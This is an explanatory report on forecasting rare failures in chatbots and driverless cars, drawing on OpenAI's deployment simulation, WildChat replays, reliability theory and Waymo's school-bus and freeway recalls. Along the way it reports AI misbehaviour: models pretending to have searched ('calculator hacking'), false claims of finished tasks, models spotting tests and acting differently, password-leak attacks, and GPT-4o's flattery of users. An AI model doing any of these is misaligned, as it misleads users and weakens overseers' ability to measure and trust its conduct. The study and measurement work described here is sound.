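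The forecast is too high if very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and too low if they are more common.

The worst estimation errors occur when the test misses a rare but dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million queries will probably contain none of these, but a large release will receive some. The scores of the ordinary queries may carry no information about the dangerous ones, in which case no method of extrapolating from those scores will help.

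Underestimates seem to occur with real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with earlier versions of ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would open its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. A developer therefore shouldn't count on the forecasts' upward bias as a safety margin.

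Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures fall where the line predicts. In one experiment, they told a small model to keep a password secret and made the most effective attacks so rare that a test set would usually miss them. Training cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. Training a model against a measure can also make that measure unreliable. For example, a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, where the score would miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in two larger models by sampling thousands of longer replies, and found no leaks after training.

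### Making rare answers easier to find

Jones and colleagues relied mostly on the probability of one exact sentence because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues used a technique called importance sampling to measure the probability of any harmful answer with less computation. They altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the change. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in 10,000, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure.

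The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, which are usually too few for plain sampling to find any failures. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can use it only on models whose developers publish them. Another objection, from Schwarzer and Niekum, is that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even in a test. This danger is small for a model that only writes text in a laboratory, but would be much greater for one that can send emails or move money.

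A method from physics can estimate the rates of even rarer failures using only the model's outputs. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied it to a very small model that writes children's stories, and treated hard-to-read text as the unwanted behaviour. Their program cuts a finished story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version, favouring harder-to-read text. After many rounds the stories become very strange, and the researchers correct for this preference to estimate how often the model would produce such stories without it.

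*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports in its lay summary that 8 million generated texts were enough to study stories that a language model would write about once in a hundred trillion attempts. Some of the strangest stories repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Such text is unlike anything in the training data, yet the model gave it a fairly high probability once the repetition had started.

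These estimates are rough, and Dorman and colleagues expect that longer runs could substantially change those for the rarest cases. Every story in the main experiment also began with the same half-sentence about a rhinoceros. Chatbot users write billions of different openings, so a developer would still have to combine this method with a forecast across queries.

### Replaying real conversations

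Jones and colleagues based their forecasts on queries written by a model, but OpenAI has a large supply of real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how the company uses past conversations to estimate a new model's failure rates. They pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model, delete everything after it, and have the new model reply. Another model then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and counts the known kinds. After the release, the researchers repeat the counts on real conversations and compare the results with their estimates.

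The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims of having finished a task, across four models in the GPT-5 series. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 of these were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four, and the researchers checked their forecasts for that model against the real rates in these conversations.

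In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the deliberately difficult prompts that OpenAI publishes results for.

That comparison makes the simulation look somewhat better than it is. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the one model for which Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were about extremism, where the prompts produced no failures with either the old or the new model and so gave no direction. When small changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

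The simulation also predicts how often each behaviour occurs. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale and a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

A high correlation is fairly easy to get here because some failures are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented facts that its own reasoning indicated were untrue in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but gave unsafe help with self-harm in only about 4. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2, gives a correlation of about 0.87.

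Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this "nothing changes" baseline for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was also closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Those are the cases a developer most needs to know about, but the developer can't tell beforehand which ones they will be.

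The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In a billion replies, the forecast rate would produce 17,000 failures and the real rate 352,000. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate roughly tripled.

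To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the same model. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the mismatch came mainly from a difference in the software that generated the replies, which OpenAI has since corrected.

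Failures are harder to estimate when a chatbot uses tools. A coding assistant may make hundreds of requests to other programs in one task, and OpenAI can't safely test an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it causes damage. Instead, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. With little information, this model produced runs that a detector mistook for real ones only 11.6% of the time. When the model was also given the original run, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the detector were guessing.

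### Models that recognise tests

Using real conversations also makes a test harder for the model to detect. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate in real use, however many queries the tester runs. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from the simulation. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

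A model that can spot a test when asked may still rarely think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that its alignment might be under evaluation 27% of the time in tests designed to tempt a model into scheming, compared with 0.018% of the time in real use and 0.007% in the simulation. According to a monitor that read the reasoning, such thoughts influenced the model's decisions more often in the tests than in the simulation. This removes one reason the simulated failure rates might be too low, but they can still be wrong, as the calculator-hacking forecast shows.

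### A public substitute for private data

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the models' failure rates with those in real use.

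The old conversations in WildChat were still useful. On three GPT-5 models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a given failure 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat messages at about the real rate, although people wrote those messages long before the model existed. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new fault if the conditions that trigger it are common enough.

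Estimates from WildChat are much less accurate for failures that depend on tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six such behaviours, including lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background, and found errors about 37 times larger than for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and so show little of what an assistant does over an hour of work. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Grading without it raised the average error for misaligned behaviours only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for models hiding their uncertainty.

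### What the methods miss

Sample size limits any method that counts failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations.

Discovering a new type of failure takes more examples than measuring a known one. When checking real conversations with GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, the audit is reliable only for types that occur at least once in 35,000 replies. A slightly rarer type could still cause more than 28,000 failures in every billion replies.

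The forecast of Jones and colleagues can estimate failure rates below these limits because it uses near misses, but someone has to decide in advance which behaviour to score. It would have been little help in finding calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, because nobody would have thought to measure the probability of a behaviour they had never seen. Replaying a large number of ordinary conversations and searching the replies is a better way to find unforeseen behaviours. Williams and colleagues suggest combining some of the advantages of both methods by replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skewed sample, much as importance sampling does.

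Neither approach can cover uses that are missing from the data. Conversations from before the launch of Dots would not show how a model behaves when it signs in to a website with a user's stored password. OpenAI's study also left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so it could easily have missed a failure that occurs mainly with uploaded documents. Because the simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, it can't show how a user would respond or what the model would do next. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

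Jones and colleagues suggest that developers collect realistic queries from earlier use or from a small trial release. A limited rollout can therefore improve a forecast if early users make the same kinds of requests as later ones. A company that starts with subscribers on its most expensive plan is forecasting what would happen if a billion people used the chatbot the way those subscribers do.

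## How many different faults appear, and how many are noticed

A failure rate does not show how many different faults caused the failures. A thousand failures might come from one fault that engineers could repair in a week, or from a thousand faults that each appeared once. In the second case, repairing one fault would barely change the failure rate.

### Faults that appear once in thousands of years

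Edward Adams of IBM published a study of this problem in 1984, using customers' reports of errors in the company's software from 1975 to 1980. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), a third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of running time.

Customers could find such rare faults within six years because many of them ran the same software. If 1,000 customers each run a program for a year, a fault that causes an average of one failure per 5,000 years of use has an 18% chance of appearing for at least one of them. If the program has 500 such faults, about 90 will appear, although each customer has only about a one-in-ten chance of encountering any.

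The developer's own testers would almost certainly miss any particular fault that causes a failure only once in 5,000 years, or about 44 million hours. Ladkin puts the practical limit of testing at faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours.

Adams found that most of the benefit of repairs came from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which customers met early. For most faults that turned up much later, he thought a typical customer should install the repair only after the fault caused trouble, because repairs take work and can introduce new errors. This advice makes less sense for a company whose users all share one chatbot, because a fault that each user would meet once in 5,000 years would still cause about 550 failures a day among a billion users.

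### A limit on the remaining failure rate

As people use a system, they run into its faults and engineers repair them. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield calculated the highest failure rate a system could still have after a given amount of use. They assumed that the pattern of use stays the same, that engineers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure, and that repairing one fault does not affect the others.

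Take a fault that causes failures at a rate of r per use. The chance that it has caused none in t uses, and is therefore still there, is e^(−rt). On average, the fault adds this much to the remaining failure rate:

r × e^(−rt)

After a million uses, faults with different rates compare as follows:

| Failure rate of the fault | Chance that it is still there | Average contribution per billion uses |
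| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 failures |
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 368 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 90 |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 |

Engineers have almost certainly repaired the most frequent fault, and the rarest one is probably still there but does little. The largest contribution comes from somewhere in between. To find it, set the derivative with respect to r to zero:

e^(−rt) × (1 − rt) = 0

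This gives r = 1/t, and a fault with that rate contributes 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, so N faults together contribute at most N/(et).

Suppose a chatbot starts with 1,000 faults. After 100 million conversations, its expected failure rate is at most 1,000 ÷ (2.718 × 100 million), or about 3.7 per million conversations. After a billion conversations, the limit is about 0.37 per million. If the chatbot has a billion conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 3,700 failures a day and the second about 370.

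By this formula, the limit on failures per day does not depend on how many conversations a chatbot holds each day. If it has held u conversations a day for d days, then t = ud, and the limit is u × N/(e × ud), which simplifies to N/(ed). With 1,000 faults, the limit after 30 days is about 12 failures a day, whether the chatbot holds a million conversations a day or a billion. Faults appear sooner in the larger service, but its engineers also repair them sooner.

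If daily use instead suddenly rose tenfold after those 30 days, the limit would jump to about 123 failures a day and take 27 days to fall back to 12. Growing slowly would avoid the jump but would not reduce the total number of failures, because under these assumptions each fault causes only one failure before engineers repair it. Slow growth helps because real repairs take time, and a fault that goes unrepaired for a month does far more damage with a billion users than with a million.

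Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with records from several real and experimental systems. In one experiment on three programs with 31 faults between them, most of the gaps between failures were longer than the bound required. The one gap that was far too short came from a faulty repair. Telephone exchange software also did better than the bound much of the time, but it became less reliable after long use, apparently because newly installed exchanges used it differently.

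The bound tends to be pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the most troublesome rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* (2003), Bishop and Bloomfield argue that real rates are much more spread out. A program reaches a piece of code through a series of branches, each with its own probability, and multiplying many probabilities produces a wide range of results. In data on several IBM products, about two-thirds of the faults would have rates within a factor of 13 to 33 of the median. Bishop and Bloomfield found that the original bound could be two or three times too high for complex software like this.

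A bigger difficulty for chatbots is that nobody knows N. Engineers can roughly estimate the number of faults in ordinary software from the length of the program. Ladkin reports that good practice leaves less than one fault per 1,000 lines of code. But engineers can't do this for a language model, whose faults are hard to even tell apart.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Researchers can estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear without knowing how many kinds there are. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and ecologists use it to estimate what share of the animals in an area belong to species they have not yet seen. If a random sample of n observations contains f₁ kinds that appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is f₁/n.

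Suppose reviewers check a million randomly chosen chatbot replies, sort the failures into 40 kinds, and see 12 of those kinds only once. The chance that the next reply will contain a new kind of failure is then about 12 in a million. A billion replies would contain about 12,000 failures of kinds the reviewers never saw. These failures are very unlikely to be all of one kind, because a kind that common would have appeared about 12 times in the million replies. There could be a dozen unseen kinds, or thousands that each occur a few times.

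The estimate works because a kind of failure with probability p has a chance of np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once in n replies. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which almost equals p(1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that the kind is missing from the first n replies and appears in the next one. The sum of these chances over all kinds is therefore about the average value of f₁/n. The estimate applies only while people keep using the chatbot in the same way, and it is unreliable if reviewers split one kind of failure into several or lump several together.

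Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied the species analogy to fuzzing, a kind of automated testing in which one program generates many inputs and another checks whether any expose a security flaw. Two years later, "Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery", by Böhme and Brandon Falk, reported tests of almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines could find the same flaws in half the time. Finding more flaws in the same time was much harder, and each additional one might require doubling the number of machines. At that rate, if one machine finds ten flaws in a day, finding 20 in a day would take 1,024 machines.

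One would expect this if failure rates are spread over many orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in use then reveals roughly the same number of new faults. Going from a million conversations to a billion would reveal about as many as going from 1,000 to a million, but it takes a thousand times as much use.

Variety among the people looking for faults can slow this decline. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) compares a simple form of fuzzing with the people who report flaws to companies for a reward. In both cases, the rate of new discoveries falls as a power of time. Each time the length of the search grows tenfold, the fuzzer's rate drops to a hundredth or less of its previous value, while the crowd's drops only to about 40%. This is probably because people try different things, while the fuzzer repeats one strategy. A million users may therefore find faults that a developer's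 automated tests would miss even after a billion attempts.

AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) puts the cost of one campaign with Anthropic's Mythos model at less than $417 to $833 per finding, if it produced 24 to 48 findings. Someone still has to check the results. In a project on the Firefox browser, it took about five reports to get one accepted vulnerability. By the paper's rough estimate, checking those reports would cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, and generating them $227 to $909. If each new flaw takes twice as much searching as the last, making the search ten times cheaper pays for only three or four more flaws. A new model may find more if it searches differently.

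### Waymo's school-bus repair

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assumes that engineers repair each fault once it appears. Waymo's failures around school buses are a useful test of this assumption because they happened in public and one city had cameras on its buses.

The fault came from a software update, released on August 20, 2025, that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had already designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA, after the update a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. Most of the fleet got the new software in mid-September. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, before the fault existed, so that driving could not have revealed it.

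On September 22 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while students were getting off. WXIA-TV, a local station, aired a video (Michigan Public, 2025). That was the only incident NHTSA listed when it opened its investigation in October, but the agency thought there had very likely been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

On the same day, Waymo's own monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. This may be a separate incident, since the Atlanta car stopped. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the fault. They updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17, about eight weeks after the first known incident. By the time Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, all of them had the new software.

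The best evidence on whether the repair worked comes from Austin, Texas. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. The cameras recorded passings that might otherwise have gone unreported. By November 20 the district had documented 19 passings by Waymo's cars, five of them after Waymo assured it on November 5 that updates were in place. In one case, a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter, quoted in TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

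Some of those five cars may still have had the old software, because Waymo did not finish the update until November 17. Later incidents are harder to explain. In early December the district let Waymo test two cars around seven of its buses for four hours, but two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described one of the January incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

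This was the same failure as before, but it had a different immediate cause. The car would have passed the bus even if Waymo's update worked perfectly. When failures continue after a repair, counting them can't show whether the repair didn't work or other faults are causing the same failure.

Repairs can also cause new faults. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) describes this as common. Bishop and Bloomfield considered this problem as well as delayed repairs. If a fault has to cause d failures before engineers repair it, the bound rises to Nd/(et), so needing five failures per fault makes it five times higher. If a repair creates a new fault, earlier use provides no evidence about that fault, and t for that fault is counted from the repair. Bishop and Bloomfield thought such effects would matter less after long use. That is less reassuring when a developer keeps releasing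 new software, as Waymo does.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

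The update may still have had some effect. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair. If the later incidents all took place in the four months from mid-November to mid-March, they could outnumber the earlier ones even if the monthly number had fallen by almost half. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile could have fallen further. Outsiders can't work out the real change because the total number of incidents isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. But the bound would require the failures to stop when Waymo completed the update, and they clearly did not.

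Waymo also claimed in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It refused the district's request to suspend service while students travelled to and from school.

Austin's cameras allow a rough comparison with human drivers, though the comparison includes the months before the repair. The district records a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year, or perhaps 3,500 in the first half of the school year. Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of the half-year figure. Waymo's cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that came upon a stopped school bus.

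### From failures to reports

Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations by Waymo's cars, far fewer than Austin's. Waymo's cars may have met fewer school buses in Atlanta, or people may have noticed a smaller share of the violations. The number of failures that surface depends on four things:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported

Reports can therefore rise while a system gets safer. Suppose a company halves its cars' failure rate just as cities install more cameras and news coverage encourages people to report what they see:

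| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rides | 10 million | 10 million |
| Failures per million rides | 10 | 5 |
| Failures | 100 | 50 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 60% |
| Share of those reported | 20% | 50% |
| Reports | 2 | 15 |

Someone who saw only the reports would conclude that the cars had become more than seven times as dangerous. They could also make the opposite mistake if people got used to a failure and stopped reporting it.

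In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for information that would help separate these effects. It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the relevant exposure. It also asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and whether police or schools had issued a citation. Waymo is probably noticing a large share of incidents if its own monitoring found most of them before anyone complained. But if it learned of most of them from Austin's cameras, it is probably missing many in cities without cameras.

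Legal duties to report can raise the last share in the formula, but only for the failures they cover. Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag going off. They must report less serious crashes once a month if the damage exceeds $1,000.

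The order requires companies to report only crashes, so a company can comply fully without ever reporting a car that wrongly passes a school bus but hits nothing. California has partly closed this gap. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the state. This still depends on a police officer seeing the violation.

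There is no similar count for chatbots. A California law in force since January 2026, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death. Dangerous medical advice or a false claim to have cancelled a subscription would not normally qualify. Companies don't have to publish how many conversations their chatbots have, so even a complete list of bad replies would not give a failure rate.

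### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A chatbot can also fail very often without anyone warning about it before release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and encouraging bad decisions.

On May 2, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong. Its offline tests, which score a model's answers before release, had generally looked good. In a trial on a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it. The company gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it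 later called wrong.

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of the problem to change the model's hidden instructions as a temporary fix, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was much faster than Waymo's eight weeks, partly because OpenAI could go back to an older model without first finding the cause.

Flattery was common enough that even a small trial must have contained many examples, so sample size does not explain why the trial missed the problem. But a single flattering reply can pass for a friendly one, and the person receiving it may be the least likely to object. If only one user in 100,000 recognised the flattery as a fault and complained publicly, a trial with 10,000 users would have about a 10% chance of producing a complaint. A release to 500 million people, roughly the number using ChatGPT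 each week at the time, would produce about 5,000. People could also compare replies online and see that the chatbot was praising everyone.

A larger trial might even have made OpenAI more confident in the update, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and their approval counted as evidence that the model was ready. Users' approval was also contributing to the fault. The update had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

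OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before releasing a model and would be willing to block a release over concerns about behaviour, even if the metrics looked good. Taking the testers' doubts seriously would probably have done more to prevent this failure than adding users to the trial. Automated audits of replayed conversations, which OpenAI introduced later, might also catch such a change, provided the auditing model does not rate flattery as good service.

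## More use and more kinds of use

Most expansions of a service bring both more use and more kinds of use, so the two are easy to confuse. Breaking down the overall failure rate by context shows that they affect failures differently.

### The failure rate as a weighted sum

Suppose people use a system in k different contexts. Let wᵢ be the share of all use that takes place in context i, and pᵢ the failure rate there. The overall failure rate is

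p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where the shares add up to 1. Each context contributes its failure rate multiplied by its share of the use, so a rare context can matter a great deal if the system does badly in it. Take an invented driverless taxi service that drives 1% of its miles through freeway work zones:

| Context | Share of miles | Failures per million miles | Contribution to the overall rate |
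| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary roads | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| Freeway work zones | 1% | 500 | 5.00 |
| All driving | 100% | | 5.99 |

Work zones account for 1% of the miles and 83% of the failures. If engineers eliminated every failure on ordinary roads, the overall rate would fall by only 17%, whereas halving the rate in work zones would cut it by 42%. The overall rate of about six failures per million miles describes neither context well.

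Now suppose the company keeps its cars off freeways, so they never drive through work zones. The overall rate is then 1 per million miles, whether the cars would handle work zones perfectly or fail in every one. When the company lets the cars onto freeways, the rate jumps to 5.99 per million miles, although the cars haven't changed.

More driving on familiar streets reveals little about failures on freeways. By the rule of three, ten million street miles without a failure give an upper bound of 0.3 failures per million miles, and ten million more lower it to 0.15. The bound for freeways, where the cars haven't driven, stays at 100%. For the same reason, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes on other roads is no basis for judging its freeway driving.

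Street miles are good evidence about faults that would show up equally on a new kind of road, because the brakes, the lidar and much of the software are the same. They are weak evidence about how those parts work together under new conditions. A car may recognise a cone well at 25 miles per hour and still make a bad choice at 65, with a lorry close behind. The flooded-road fault likewise occurred only on higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

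A developer can learn about a rare context much faster by seeking it out, provided somebody has thought of it. If work zones make up 1% of normal driving, a company has to drive about 300,000 miles to cover 3,000 miles of them by chance. It could instead send test cars straight to work zones, or lay out cones on a private track. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's expansion process, which includes closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads.

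Shifts in use can also hide progress. If the invented taxi service halves its failure rate both in work zones and elsewhere, but work zones grow from 1% to 3% of its miles, its overall rate still rises by a third, from 5.99 to 7.99 failures per million miles. A chatbot's overall failure rate can rise in the same way, with no change to the model, if its users move on to tasks that it handles badly.

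### Where new contexts come from

Companies add some contexts deliberately, by opening new places or functions, as Waymo did when it let passengers ride on freeways. They choose the date and can prepare tests for the new context in advance.

New kinds of users bring out other failures. A chatbot used first by programmers and later by teenagers will get different questions, even if its functions stay the same. Existing users can also change their habits, as when people had much longer conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot than the company had expected. Driverless taxis get unusual customers too, such as a San Francisco prankster who arranged for 50 Waymo cars to be ordered to the same street, in an episode linked from Sataua's article.

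The world can also change while the system stays the same. A road crew closes a lane overnight, and a street a car has driven a thousand times becomes a work zone. A shop redesigns its website, and an assistant that could request a refund there last week presses the wrong button.

A limited rollout gives a developer good control over where a system operates and which functions it offers. It gives less control over users, because the developer can choose who gets access but not what they do with it. It also cannot prevent conditions from changing, so a company that maps a district and restricts its cars to it will still encounter new situations there.

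Software updates change the failure rates pᵢ, possibly in contexts where the previous version did well, but leave the shares the same. Waymo's school-bus fault came from such an update.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, according to Sataua. Waymo came to allow freeway driving in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto.

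The trouble that led to the first recall began in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, lists one incident on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo suspended freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on the problem, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

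On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) quotes a passenger's post from the next day about a car that "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops."

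Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19 and paused the rides nationwide. On June 8 its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all fifth-generation cars able to drive themselves on freeways. Press accounts usually report 13 incidents. The filing also mentions "other events" that it does not count, so 13 is a minimum.

Waymo installed new software on the cars between June 16 and June 29. It was meant to recognise freeway work zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help a car that entered one anyway.

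According to the filing, Waymo returned to freeways on June 25, but the press reported it a month later. On July 29 Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, described freeway driving as just restarting, and KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) named Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The most likely explanation is that Waymo spent that month driving on freeways without public passengers.

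The failures then resumed, with eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers's report on Waymo's November recall filing. These presumably include what happened on November 5, when three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

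On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On November 9, three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's from freeways on November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

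Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways until it had one. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on November 6.

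The closed-lane recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488, including sixth-generation cars, so the rise from June's 3,871 does not mean that another 617 cars had driven into work zones.

### Breadth, amount of use or an incomplete repair

Waymo attributes the recalls to its expansion into more difficult driving conditions. In June it said it had found "an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. In November a spokesperson called the new recalls standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments", in a statement Wilkins quotes. The DMV's explanation is closer to an incomplete repair, since it cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones that had continued despite Waymo's corrective actions and restrictions.

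Of the 24 incidents in the two filings, 18 took place on four days: five on April 19, seven on May 18, three on November 5 and three on November 9 (assuming that the Burlingame cars are among the eight). This clustering counts against the idea that the amount of use was the main cause. If the cars had always had a small chance of entering a closed lane on any freeway mile, and the public service had only driven enough miles for it to happen, the failures should have been spread fairly evenly over the miles.

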